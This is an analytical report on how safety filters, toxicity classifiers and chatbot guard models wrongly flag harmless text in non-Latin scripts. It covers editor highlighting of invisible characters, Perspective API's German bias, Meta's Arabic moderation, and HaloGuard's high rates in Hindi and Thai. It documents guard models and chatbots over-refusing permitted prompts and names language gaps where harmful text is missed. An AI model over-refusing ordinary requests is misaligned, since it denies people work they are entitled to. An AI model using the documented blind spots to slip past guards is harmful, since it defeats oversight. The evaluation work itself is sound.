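People who wrote in other scripts then complained. In *vscode after update (November 2021 (version 1.63)) Unicode highlighting*, Sheibak asked how to allow Persian letters after the editor warned that ه could be confused with a Latin "o". The answer was to add letters to a list one at a time, because entering a range didn't work. Scissors38th found boxes around almost every Greek letter, and a user in *Fix issue With VS Code* had the same problem with the Arabic letter ا.

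The developers narrowed the rule twice in the next few months. Visual Studio Code's *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022) added a setting that allows characters common in chosen languages. By default, these are the languages of the editor and the operating system, but the setting supported only languages the editor had been translated into. A Persian programmer whose computer runs in English gains nothing from the default. The setting also reflects the user's language, not the document's, so it would be hard to copy in a chatbot whose server receives messages in many languages.

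Visual Studio Code's *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022) describes a change to highlighting in trusted folders. The editor no longer highlights a character inside a word of non-ASCII characters if at least one of them can't be confused with ASCII. In the Persian word خانه‌ها, the ZWNJ isn't highlighted because خ doesn't look like any Latin letter. All three texts in the table should have no highlights under this rule.

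Some false positives remain. Every letter of the Russian word сахар ("sugar") resembles a Latin one, so the editor would still highlight it unless Russian is an allowed language. The exception also doesn't cover a Latin brand name with a Persian ending, because the word contains ASCII letters.

The highlight doesn't stop anyone from working, but people who find it annoying often turn it off. A reply in *Why some characters are marked out?*, a forum thread about the AI code editor Cursor, recommends turning it off for a file of game translations. The user then also loses the warning about real attacks.

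Developers can also limit a check to the places where the threat exists. In *Bidirectional characters in LTR languages post security fix*, a user of the forum software Discourse worried that a fix for direction controls would make Hebrew and Arabic unreadable. The developers replied that the fix applied only to code blocks. Visual Studio Code similarly excluded Markdown documents, which are mostly prose, from its highlighting by default. A chatbot can't easily copy this approach, because hidden instructions in prose are just as dangerous to it.

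Ordinary writers also need some direction characters more than others. Debian's *unicode-trojan* rule for checking software packages lists both the Arabic letter mark and override characters, which force text to run in one direction, as potential security risks. In a discussion of *Exposing Trojan Source exploits in Emacs* (2021), a commenter who uses bidirectional text every day wondered whether the overrides had any practical use. If that experience is typical, flagging overrides causes Arabic and Hebrew writers little trouble, while flagging the letter mark affects people who only want a page range to appear in the right order.

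Some Persian complaints concern software that displays ZWNJ badly, not security checks. Cheraghi (2021), in *zero width non-joiner (ZWNJ) renders as its Unicode codepoint &lt;200c&gt;*, reported that the text editor Vim printed the character's code in the middle of Persian words. The note-taking program Obsidian showed red dots, and WhiteNoise (2021), in *Zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) character shown as red dots in editor mode*, promised a fix in the next release. Users may also want the character removed in some places. In *Do not use ZWNJ and ZWJ in post name (slug and url)*, behzadian asked the WordPress developers to keep it out of web addresses because it made them ugly, but noted that simply deleting it from پیامک‌ها ("text messages") produces a misspelling.

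All of these people could see that something was wrong. A chatbot user normally can't see the cleaned prompt, which may be why Persian, Sinhala and Khmer users seem not to have publicly reported comparable problems with AI filters.

### Why the false-positive rate is still unknown

Anyone who knows a rule and a text's code points can work out exactly what the rule will do to the text, so the table could be filled in without test data. The FPR on live traffic also depends on writers' habits. For a rule that blocks any text with a ZWNJ, the FPR is the share of harmless texts that contain one. None of the checks in the table seems to have a published FPR for Persian, Sinhala or Khmer.

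A company could inexpensively test an invisible-character check by running it on ordinary prompts and counting how many it flags. *Haris (حارس)*, a guard library designed mainly for Arabic, isn't an invisible-character check, but its developers tested its rules this way on 4,000 ordinary Arabic prompts. They also use a false-positive limit to decide whether a new version is ready for release.

A company that measures only its overall FPR could miss the problem. Suppose that 1% of a product's harmless messages are in Persian, 40% of those contain a ZWNJ, and the check blocks every message that contains one. If it blocks no other harmless messages, its overall FPR is 0.4%, but its FPR for Persian messages is 40%.

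## Do toxicity classifiers flag harmless text more often in non-Latin scripts?

Published tests show no consistent pattern. In the broadest comparison, a toxicity classifier flagged harmless Mandarin sentences more often than English ones, and harmless Arabic sentences less often. The clearest case of a classifier misjudging a whole language is in German, which uses the Latin alphabet.

Unlike an invisible-character check, a toxicity classifier learns from examples, so researchers can measure its error rates only by running it on sentences that people have already judged harmless or harmful. Few have done this in non-Latin scripts.

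### Perspective API and German

Perspective API is a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that covers more than 20 languages. It estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Reddit, *The New York Times* and *El País* have used it. In *Toxic Bias* (2024), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues tested whether it treats German differently from other languages.

The researchers first scored 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries. German speakers might have been ruder, so the researchers machine-translated a second set of tweets, about COVID-19 vaccines, into English. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations.

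German tweets typically scored 0.085 lower after machine translation into English, while Italian tweets scored about the same. Machine translation can soften insults, but that can't easily explain the German drop, because when the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German translations also scored higher than the English ones.

The effect on moderation depends on the threshold. At 0.7, Perspective's recommended threshold, a moderator would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. The median increase across all thresholds was about 430%, which Nogara and colleagues describe as four times more. A university news article by Lee, *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, wrongly reports the fourfold figure as the result at the default threshold.

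The researchers considered whether letters such as ä, ö and ü were distorting the classifier's scores. German tweets with at least one non-ASCII character had a median score of 0.08, compared with 0.07 for those without. In both groups, a few exact scores appeared unusually often, and the ten most common made up more than 10% of all German scores. Tweets from Sweden, where ä and ö are ordinary letters, had no such peaks. The researchers could not find any words that reliably produced the peaks, so the cause remains unknown.

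They then scored more than 10,000 Wikipedia summaries each in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and found no peaks either. This makes it unlikely that those languages had the same fault as German, but it isn't much evidence about their false-positive rates (FPRs). Encyclopedia summaries contain little of the slang, joking and swearing that classifiers tend to misread, so Perspective could still have flagged a great deal of harmless Arabic chat. The summaries also weren't translations of one another, so the researchers couldn't compare scores for the same content, as they had for German.

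A better test would use everyday messages translated by people into Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. There is little time left to run one, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw won't help customers move to another tool. A website that switches to a different classifier will need to test it in each language, because the findings about Perspective, including the fault in German and its absence in Arabic, probably won't apply to the new classifier.

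### Harmless look-alikes in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran their five systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose sentences native-speaking experts wrote or validated. They used 882 to 973 harmless sentences per language, all of which resemble hate speech. Some mention a minority group, some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and some swear without attacking anyone. They also used 138 to 145 hateful sentences per language, which express hate implicitly, without slurs, swearing or open insults.

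The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, another guard model. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, followed by the percentage of implicit hate missed. The European column is a simple average over English and seven other languages, all in Latin script.

| System | English | Eight European languages | Arabic | Mandarin | Romanised Hindi |
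|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 30.9 / 72.9 | 4.3 / 100.0 | 41.5 / 54.3 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 48.2 / 39.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 / 15.0 | 45.5 / 26.6 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2 / 8.6 | 28.2 / 12.3 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 62.3 / 3.2 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 61.2 / 5.7 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

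Only some of the first numbers for Arabic and Mandarin are higher than the European average. If non-Latin script reliably caused false positives, all of them would be. For Mandarin, the toxicity classifier is 14 points above that average, but all three guard models are below it. For Arabic, PolyGuard is 7 points above, the large Qwen3Guard is level, and the other three systems are below.

The European languages also differ a lot from one another. The toxicity classifier flagged 39.1% of harmless sentences in Dutch and 57.8% in Portuguese, so its 61.8% in Mandarin is only slightly above the European range. For the two larger guard models, FPRs varied across all eleven languages no more than they would by chance.

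Some of the differences probably come from the test sentences. The multilingual version uses new sentences written for each language to fit the same categories, not translations of the English ones, so one language's sentences may be harder. Only the English set includes reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs. Most systems handle reclaimed slurs poorly, which may inflate the English false positive rates and hide a small disadvantage for Arabic or Mandarin.

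The study covers only two non-Latin writing systems, because its Hindi sentences are in Latin letters. It has no results for Devanagari, Thai, Burmese or Cyrillic. None of its eleven languages is very short of digital text.

The word list's results depend on how many of a language's words it contains and how the researchers search for them. Its developers built it partly by machine translation from an Italian list. In most languages the researchers searched for whole words, but written Chinese has no spaces between words, so in Mandarin they searched for the listed terms anywhere in the sentence. This search matches any sentence containing 黑人 ("Black people"), whether harmless or hateful. Arabic writers attach "and", "the" and some prepositions to the following word, so a whole-word search would miss a listed word written this way. This may partly explain the low rate of 4.3%.

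### Why a low rate can be a bad sign

The Arabic results for Qwen3Guard show how an FPR can mislead on its own. The share of harmless sentences flagged was 15 percentage points lower with the large version than with the small one in both English and Arabic. But the share of implicit hate that the model missed fell from 15.0% to 8.6% in English and rose from 49.7% to 63.4% in Arabic. The larger model was better at distinguishing harmless sentences from implicit hate in English, while in Arabic it mostly flagged fewer sentences of both kinds.

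Romanised Hindi is a more extreme case for the guard models as well as the word list. Each of the three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences and missed more implicit hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language. The toxicity classifier flagged 57.7% of the harmless Hindi sentences and missed 18.6% of the hateful ones, so it evidently detects something in romanised Hindi that the guard models miss.

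PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless sentences in Arabic, its highest rate in any language, though the difference from other languages is small enough to be chance. It also missed 15.9% of implicit hate in Arabic, compared with at most 5.7% in every other language except Hindi, and that difference is too large to be chance.

Sabadin and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. They calculated how often a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.50 on this measure, and a perfect system would score 1.00.

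| System | English | Arabic | Mandarin | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers (comparable measure) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The two guard models did nearly as well in Mandarin as in English, but little better than guessing in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both languages. No threshold would make either model good at this task in Arabic. The toxicity classifier was close to guessing in every language and did worst in English, so its many false positives in English can't be due to an unfamiliar script.

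Sabadin and both co-authors work for or advise Tuteliq, which sells software for detecting harmful messages, and their paper argues for the company's approach. They didn't test Tuteliq's product.

### English and Ukrainian in a commercial detector

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested this on a Tuteliq product designed to detect fraud, recruitment of people to move stolen money, social engineering, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. Of these, only bullying is close to what a toxicity classifier is meant to detect. A firm that Tuteliq had engaged paid for the study. Tuteliq provided free access to the product but had no editorial control.

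The test set has 2,332 messages written by language models, about half of them harmless. Most of the harmless ones are deliberately hard to classify, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning or friends joking about a bet. A message counted as flagged if the software recommended any action on it.

The software flagged nine of about 700 harmless English messages, a false positive rate of 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.7–2.4%). It flagged seven of about 160 harmless messages originally written in Ukrainian, a rate of 4.3% (2.1–8.7%). Although the two intervals overlap, a standard significance test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance alone is a fairly unlikely explanation for the difference.

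The difference may still have little to do with Ukrainian. All seven flagged Ukrainian messages were of one type, which Tuzhykov made by removing the harmful part of a message while keeping most of the words. The software flagged 7 of 36 such messages in Ukrainian and 3 of 111 in English. It flagged none of the 12 that Tuzhykov had translated from English into Ukrainian.

Tuzhykov couldn't tell whether the Ukrainian originals had kept more harmful content than intended or the software was worse at judging such messages in Ukrainian. In an early batch, a language model checking the work judged that 38 of 71 messages of this type were still harmful after being edited to make them harmless, and Tuzhykov had to replace them. If a few of the flagged Ukrainian messages were still harmful, the software was right to flag them, and the true FPR in Ukrainian is lower than 4.3%.

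The software rarely flagged other harmless messages in Cyrillic. It flagged 0.8% of all harmless Ukrainian translations, and no harmless messages in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, or in text that switched between the two languages. Across these groups and the original Ukrainian, it flagged eight of about 370 harmless messages, or 2.2%.

The software also caught slightly more of the harmful messages in original Ukrainian (92.6%) than in English (88.6%). Together with the higher FPR, this is consistent with a slight tendency to flag Ukrainian more often in general. A small change to the Ukrainian threshold might bring the two languages' rates closer together, but seven false positives are too few to base a threshold on.

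Across three identical runs, 3.2% of all messages received different decisions. The company was also releasing new versions almost daily. In a run on the next version, with extra information about the type of conversation, the false positive rate across all languages rose from 1.6% to 2.4%.

Tuteliq's rates of 1–4% are far below the 40–60% common in the HateCheck tests. This doesn't show that the commercial product is more accurate, because the two studies used different messages and tested for different kinds of harm.

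### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

The best-documented example of how a large platform treats real posts, as opposed to test sentences, is Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for an independent investigation. Meta hired the consultancy BSR, which published its findings in September 2022.

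BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. In Hebrew, the larger problem was harmful content that stayed up. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software found far more suspected violations in Arabic. Similarly, the word list in the HateCheck tests flagged many harmless sentences in languages where it contained many words, and missed hate in languages where it contained few. Arabic and Hebrew both use non-Latin scripts, so the use of a non-Latin script can't explain the difference between them.

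BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because the dialect is less common. The classifier was also trained on the decisions of human reviewers who might not have understood the dialect, since Meta didn't reliably send posts to reviewers who did.

Other wrong removals had legal causes. Meta has to follow American law on terrorist organisations, and the government's list disproportionately contains groups that identify as Muslim. The list includes Hamas, which governs Gaza, so a Palestinian who writes about local politics is more likely to break Meta's rule against praising such groups than an Israeli who does the same.

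One of the most visible errors came from a list of blocked hashtags, not a classifier. A worker at an outsourcing firm copied terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to the blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, although many people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

BSR published no error rates because the data Meta supplied weren't good enough for public release. It also had no figures for how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. Wrong removals per user don't measure the false positive rate, because they also rise when people post more. In May 2021, the number of cases for review rose to as much as ten times its usual level on some days. Arabic speakers could have lost more posts per person partly because they were posting more about the conflict.

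Wrong removals also led to penalties that lasted after the crisis. Each removal could add a strike to the user's account, and enough strikes made the account harder to find. Meta cancelled strikes when users appealed successfully, but users who never appealed kept theirs.

Meta reported in December 2025 that it had carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations (Meta, 2025). Since November 2024, it has used a system that identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending the post to moderators who are likely to understand it. The company expects this to reduce errors but hasn't published error rates from before and after the change. It has decided to do no further work on two other recommendations, which were to give users more specific reasons for their strikes and to measure the prevalence of particular kinds of hate speech, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts.

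### The word "shaheed"

Meta's rules required the removal of some harmless Arabic posts. The company removed any post that used "shaheed" (شهيد) for a person on its list of dangerous individuals, because it treated the word as equivalent to "martyr" and therefore as praise. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, published in March 2024, explains that Arabic speakers may also use the word for a soldier, the victim of an air strike or someone who died in an accident, and that it is a personal name. The Board gives the example of a resident who complains about the state of a road. If the road was named after a listed person and its name included "shaheed", Meta's rule required the company to remove the complaint. The rule also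 covered news reports, although Meta allows journalists to report on listed people using other words.

Even a classifier that applied the rule perfectly would have removed the complaint about the road, because the complaint broke the rule as written. Meta would count that removal as correct, but almost anyone else would call it a false positive. The rule wasn't limited to one script, because it covered versions of the word in other languages, which would include the Indonesian *syahid*, written in Latin letters.

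After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. The researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed, so the share that praised violence was probably higher before moderation. Some members of the Board wanted to keep the ban or relax it less, because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers and attract recruits.

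Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024) records that in July the company accepted the Board's main proposal, which was to remove these posts only if they break another rule or contain a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the Board's data team then found 19.5% more daily posts with the word among those with over 50,000 views. More harmless posts probably stayed up, but people also use the word more when there are more deaths in the news, and the figure doesn't show how many harmless posts Meta still removes.

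### What enforcement figures can't separate

Meta could wrongly remove an Arabic post about a dead relative for several reasons. The rule may have been too broad, or based on too narrow a translation of an Arabic word. A reviewer may have misread the dialect, or a classifier may have scored the post too high. The user sees the same notice in every case, and a count of successful appeals does not separate these causes.

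These causes also affect one another. Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so the classifiers can learn a mistake that a reviewer makes repeatedly. To trace an error to its source, an investigator would need the classifier's original score, the reviewer's decision and a fresh judgement from someone who speaks the dialect. Outsiders normally have none of these.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its classifier test results in a form that allows comparison between languages. It suggested using precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier finds). Meta replied that it would continue to test its classifiers but didn't intend to collect and share these figures.

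Precision and recall wouldn't have been enough to calculate an FPR anyway. The calculation also requires the number of harmful posts for each harmless one:

FPR = recall × (harmful posts ÷ harmless posts) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

A classifier can have the same precision and recall, the two published measures, in two languages and still flag harmless posts more often in one of them. With 90% precision and 80% recall, its false positive rate is about 0.09% in a language where 1% of posts are harmful and about 0.47% in one where 5% are. A harmless post in the second language is therefore about five times as likely to be flagged. BSR had no figures for the share of harmful posts in Arabic or Hebrew, so it couldn't have made this calculation.

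Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, which is more than Meta was willing to publish. Of the 24 official languages, only Greek and Bulgarian use non-Latin scripts, so their results are the ones to compare with the rest. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to also require results by language in the risk assessments that the Act mandates.

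Comparing error rates across languages would be useful only if the rates measured the same thing in each one. A rate based on successful appeals, for example, depends on how many people appeal. If Bulgarian users appealed half as often as German users after a wrong removal, a platform could make the same number of mistakes in both languages and report half as many in Bulgarian.

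## Do guard models for chatbots block more harmless prompts in non-Latin scripts?

At least one guard model does, but only in some languages. HaloGuard 1.0, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, wrongly flags harmless prompts about three times as often in Hindi and Thai as in English. In Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, it flags them about as often as in English. Many developers publish only scores that combine false positives with missed harm, so it is hard to tell whether their models do the same.

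Guard models have a different task from toxicity classifiers, so results for toxicity classifiers don't answer this question. A guard model should flag a polite request for help with a crime, and HaloGuard's developers intend their guard model to allow an insult that doesn't ask the chatbot for anything harmful. The HateCheck tests included three guard models but no text in Devanagari or Thai script.

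### The shortcut behind the weather sentence

Guard models trained on English tend to miss harmful requests in other languages, and HaloGuard's developers found this in their own early tests. They first tried to fix it by translating only the harmful half of the training data, which led the model to score the Chinese sentence about the weather as almost certainly unsafe. Because every Chinese sentence in the training data was harmful, the model could label them all correctly just by recognising the characters.

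A test of only harmful prompts would not have revealed the problem. A model that flags everything in Chinese catches every harmful Chinese prompt, so its developers could easily conclude that the translations had worked.

For the released model, the developers also translated harmless prompts, and about three quarters of its training prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean are now harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* still calls the fix partial and says the model flags some text because of its script alone. The test results could support this for Hindi and Thai, but not for Chinese, the language of the original example.

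### HaloGuard's error rates by language

The best evidence comes from PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set with about 1,700 conversations in each of 17 languages. Most of the conversations are translated from WildGuardMix, an English collection. Every language has the same conversations, so a difference between languages can't come from the choice of sentences, as it could in HateCheck.

HaloGuard 1.0 comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each table cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts missed.

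| Languages tested | Name in the paper | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 22.1 / 0.3 | 16.1 / 0.3 |
| Ten European languages | European / Semitic | 16.2 / 1.0 | 12.7 / 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | CJK | 22.5 / 1.4 | 17.6 / 1.9 |
| Arabic | Arabic-script | 22.9 / 2.0 | 17.8 / 2.6 |
| Thai | Southeast Asian | 62.7 / 8.7 | 52.6 / 12.0 |
| Hindi | Indic | 68.5 / 5.8 | 60.7 / 9.3 |

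The published error rates and accuracy scores imply that a little under 1,000 of the prompts in each language are harmless. The smaller model would have flagged roughly 670 of these in Hindi and 215 in English, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Arabic and English is less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

Within PolyGuardPrompts, the ten European languages have a lower FPR than English, and only Hindi and Thai are far above it. The paper concludes that every other language group is well above English because it compares the PolyGuardPrompts rates with English FPRs from other benchmarks (4.3% for the smaller model and 2.4% for the larger one). The paper also gives the larger model's English FPR on those other benchmarks as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another, which is another reason to compare languages only within the table.

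The high English rate shows how difficult the test is. WildGuardMix includes adversarial prompts, and many of its harmless prompts mention dangerous subjects. Someone asking for a recipe in Hindi would probably be blocked much less often than the 68.5% rate suggests, but no published rate covers everyday Hindi conversation with this model.

The developers may also have used a lower threshold in this test, where the smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts and missed only 0.3% of harmful ones. On the other English benchmarks, it flagged 4.3% and missed 9.5%. With a higher threshold, the model would flag fewer harmless Hindi prompts, but it still wouldn't be as accurate in Hindi as in English, because it already misses more harmful prompts in Hindi and would then miss even more.

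The larger model flags fewer harmless prompts in every row of the table. In English, it does so without missing more of the harmful ones. In Hindi, the FPR falls by 8 percentage points, but the share of harmful prompts missed rises from 5.8% to 9.3%. Part of the apparent improvement in Hindi is therefore probably because the model flags fewer prompts of both kinds, as happened with Qwen3Guard in Arabic.

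### Why "Indic" means Hindi

HaloGuard's training data covers eight Indic languages, so a reader could take the 68.5% as an average over Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and the others. The paper's own arithmetic shows otherwise. It gives the smaller model's average FPR across languages as 23.9%, but a simple average of the six rows is 35.8%. The published figure comes out only if each row counts once for every language that it has in PolyGuardPrompts:

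(10 × 16.2 + 3 × 22.5 + 22.1 + 22.9 + 62.7 + 68.5) ÷ 17 = 23.9

The same weights also give the larger model's average of 19.2%. Hindi is the only Indic language in PolyGuardPrompts, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. The developers' later report on HaloGuard 2.0 uses the same groups and confirms that the Indic group is Hindi and the Southeast Asian group is Thai.

This makes the Thai result more informative than its label suggests, because the rate excludes Southeast Asian languages that use Latin letters. But the table provides no evidence about Bengali, Tamil, Burmese, Persian or Urdu, although the developers trained the model on all of them. It also doesn't show a separate rate for Russian, whose Cyrillic text is part of the European average.

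The arithmetic also weakens one of the paper's claims. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the table as an internal evaluation, separate from PolyGuardPrompts, and cites the smaller model's identical overall accuracy score on both, 86.1, as reassuring. The larger model's scores also match, at 88.0. The simplest explanation is that both sets of scores come from the same test, in which case they can't confirm each other.

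### Did Hindi and Thai have too little training data?

The developers blame their training data, saying that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples, at 28.7% and 30.1%, compared with 45.4% in English. But the paper's breakdown shows even smaller shares for the groups that did well: 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, 26.7% for the European group and 27.7% for the Arabic-script group.

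The total amount of training data doesn't explain the result either. If the languages within each group had equal shares, each Indic language would make up about 1.3% of the data, the same as each European language and slightly less than Arabic at 1.4%. A shortage of harmful examples would also be an unlikely cause of too many flags, because a model trained on few harmful Hindi examples should, if anything, be more likely to pass Hindi text.

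The paper mentions two other possible causes. The developers kept more text from these groups out of training, and the translation models refused more of their harmful prompts. Neither explains why the model wrongly flags harmless Hindi prompts in particular. Hindi speakers could read a sample of these prompts to find out. The developers did review errors on the English benchmarks, and found that only 3% of the apparent false positives were labelling mistakes in the test.

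### Guarding the chatbot's answers

HaloGuard 1.0 reads only the user's prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a second guard model that reads the chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the guard estimates the probability that the answer is unsafe. The multilingual version flags an answer when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675, and the application can then stop the chatbot. A false positive could therefore cut off a harmless answer mid-sentence.

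The team tested the multilingual version on the answers in PolyGuardPrompts. Most of the answers, about 83%, are harmless.

| Languages | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% |

Hindi and Thai again have the highest FPRs, but the gaps are much smaller. Hindi's FPR is 8 percentage points above English's, compared with 46 for the smaller prompt guard. Missed harm is the bigger problem here, because the guard fails to catch more than one in five harmful answers in Hindi. Hindi speakers have more harmless answers interrupted and also get less protection.

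The two guards do different jobs, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the developers have fixed the Hindi problem. The new guard may also make more errors on unfamiliar text than these results suggest, because Lenin and colleagues created some of its training examples from its mistakes on PolyGuardPrompts.

They also report a combined accuracy score for each of the 17 languages. Nine of the ten Latin-script languages score between 85.2 and 88.4, and the tenth, Czech, scores 82.1. Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian score slightly lower than those nine, between 82.5 and 83.5. Thai (73.9) and Hindi (64.2) score much lower.

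The work on this guard also uncovered a kind of false positive that a prompt guard can't have. For example, a nurse may ask about overdose thresholds and get a safe, factual answer, which the guard flags because the question sounds dangerous. The team checked for this with 332 pairs of English answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same question. An early English version flagged the harmful answer and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. In the others, it flagged both or neither, which suggests it was judging the question.

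In the data for that early version, nearly all harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so the model could usually classify an answer without using the rest of the text. The team then added matched safe and harmful answers, and false positives on six English benchmarks fell by 38%. The main multilingual training set doesn't mark where the harm in an answer begins, so the model is trained to treat all of a harmful answer as unsafe. This could encourage the same shortcut, but it applies to all 17 languages, so it wouldn't by itself explain the poor results in Hindi.

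### What a combined score can hide

The accuracy scores above are F1 scores. F1 is a common way to summarise a guard model's performance in one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + all harmful texts)

A perfect model has an F1 of 1, usually written as 100. False positives and missed harmful prompts both lower the score, so a low F1 doesn't show which kind of error the model made. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 has an F1 of 66.2 in Hindi because it flags most of the harmless prompts. A model that flagged no harmless prompts but missed half of the harmful ones would have almost the same score.

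In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) compare their company's guard model with many others and report only F1 scores. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test set for detecting toxic text, the older guard model WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The low Arabic score probably reflects missed harm more than wrongly blocked harmless prompts. If at least half of the Arabic prompts were toxic, WildGuard caught no more than about a quarter of the toxic ones.

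A high F1 can be misleading too. The OpenGuardrails model scored 99.0 in Arabic on the same test. If 90% of the prompts were toxic, the model could have got that score with an FPR as high as 18%, because the few harmless prompts would have little effect on F1.

We can sometimes infer something about false positives from two F1 scores. Qwen3Guard's strict mode flags text labeled "Controversial" and its loose mode doesn't, so switching from strict to loose removes some flags and adds none. F1 then rises only if the share of removed flags that were correct is less than half the strict-mode F1.

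Wang and Li report results for both modes on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real conversations, and on a Chinese translation of it. With the largest Qwen3Guard, switching to loose mode raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 in English and from 68.0 to 78.7 in Chinese. This implies that, by the test's labels, about two thirds or more of the flags removed by loose mode were false positives in both languages. F1 improved more in English, so there is no sign that the "Controversial" label causes more trouble for Chinese. The test's labels are open to dispute, since Wang and Li describe ToxicChat's criteria for harm as inconsistent with those of other tests.

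Low scores also occur in languages written in Latin script. Wang and Li report RTP-LX scores separately for ten languages, and both PolyGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard scored lowest in Indonesian.

### A guard model for Indic languages

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on English and ten South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. They started from Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and used Google Translate to produce most of the training text. The model's F1 score on prompts is 89.1 in English, 88.7 in Hindi and 87.2 in Tamil, the lowest of the ten South Asian languages.

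These scores suggest that a guard model can do almost as well in Devanagari as in English. But they don't show that IndicGuard would outperform HaloGuard in Hindi. IndicGuard's test prompts come from the same translated collection as its training prompts, so they are probably easier for it than unfamiliar prompts would be. IndicGuard's F1 also averages performance on harmless and harmful prompts, while HaloGuard's measures only how well the model detects harmful ones.

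The model scored lower in languages missing from its training data. Nepali, Maithili, Sanskrit, Dogri and Konkani are usually written in Devanagari, like Hindi, but the model's scores on prompts in these languages ranged from 83.9 in Nepali to 75.3 in Konkani. Familiarity with the script was evidently not enough for the model to match its Hindi score.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard wrongly flagged 0.00% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. This figure is almost certainly meaningless. The model was right on 58.67% of all prompts, 58.57% of the harmful ones and 100% of the safe ones, which is possible only if just one of 450 prompts was safe.

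The standard XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 harmful ones. If the researchers used this set, they probably mislabelled most of the safe prompts as harmful. The model flagged 263 prompts, so at least 63 of them would have been safe, putting its actual false positive rate at 25% or more. XSTest is also in English, and the published result has no breakdown by language.

### When the chatbot itself refuses

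A harmless prompt may go unanswered because the guard model blocks it or because the chatbot itself refuses it. Both look much the same to the user, but the developer has to fix them in different places. Suppose that a guard wrongly blocks 10% of harmless prompts in some language, and the chatbot refuses 7% of those that get through. About 16% of harmless prompts then go unanswered, and replacing the guard with one that never wrongly blocked a prompt would fix little more than half of these failures. Running the same prompts with the guard switched off would separate the two causes.

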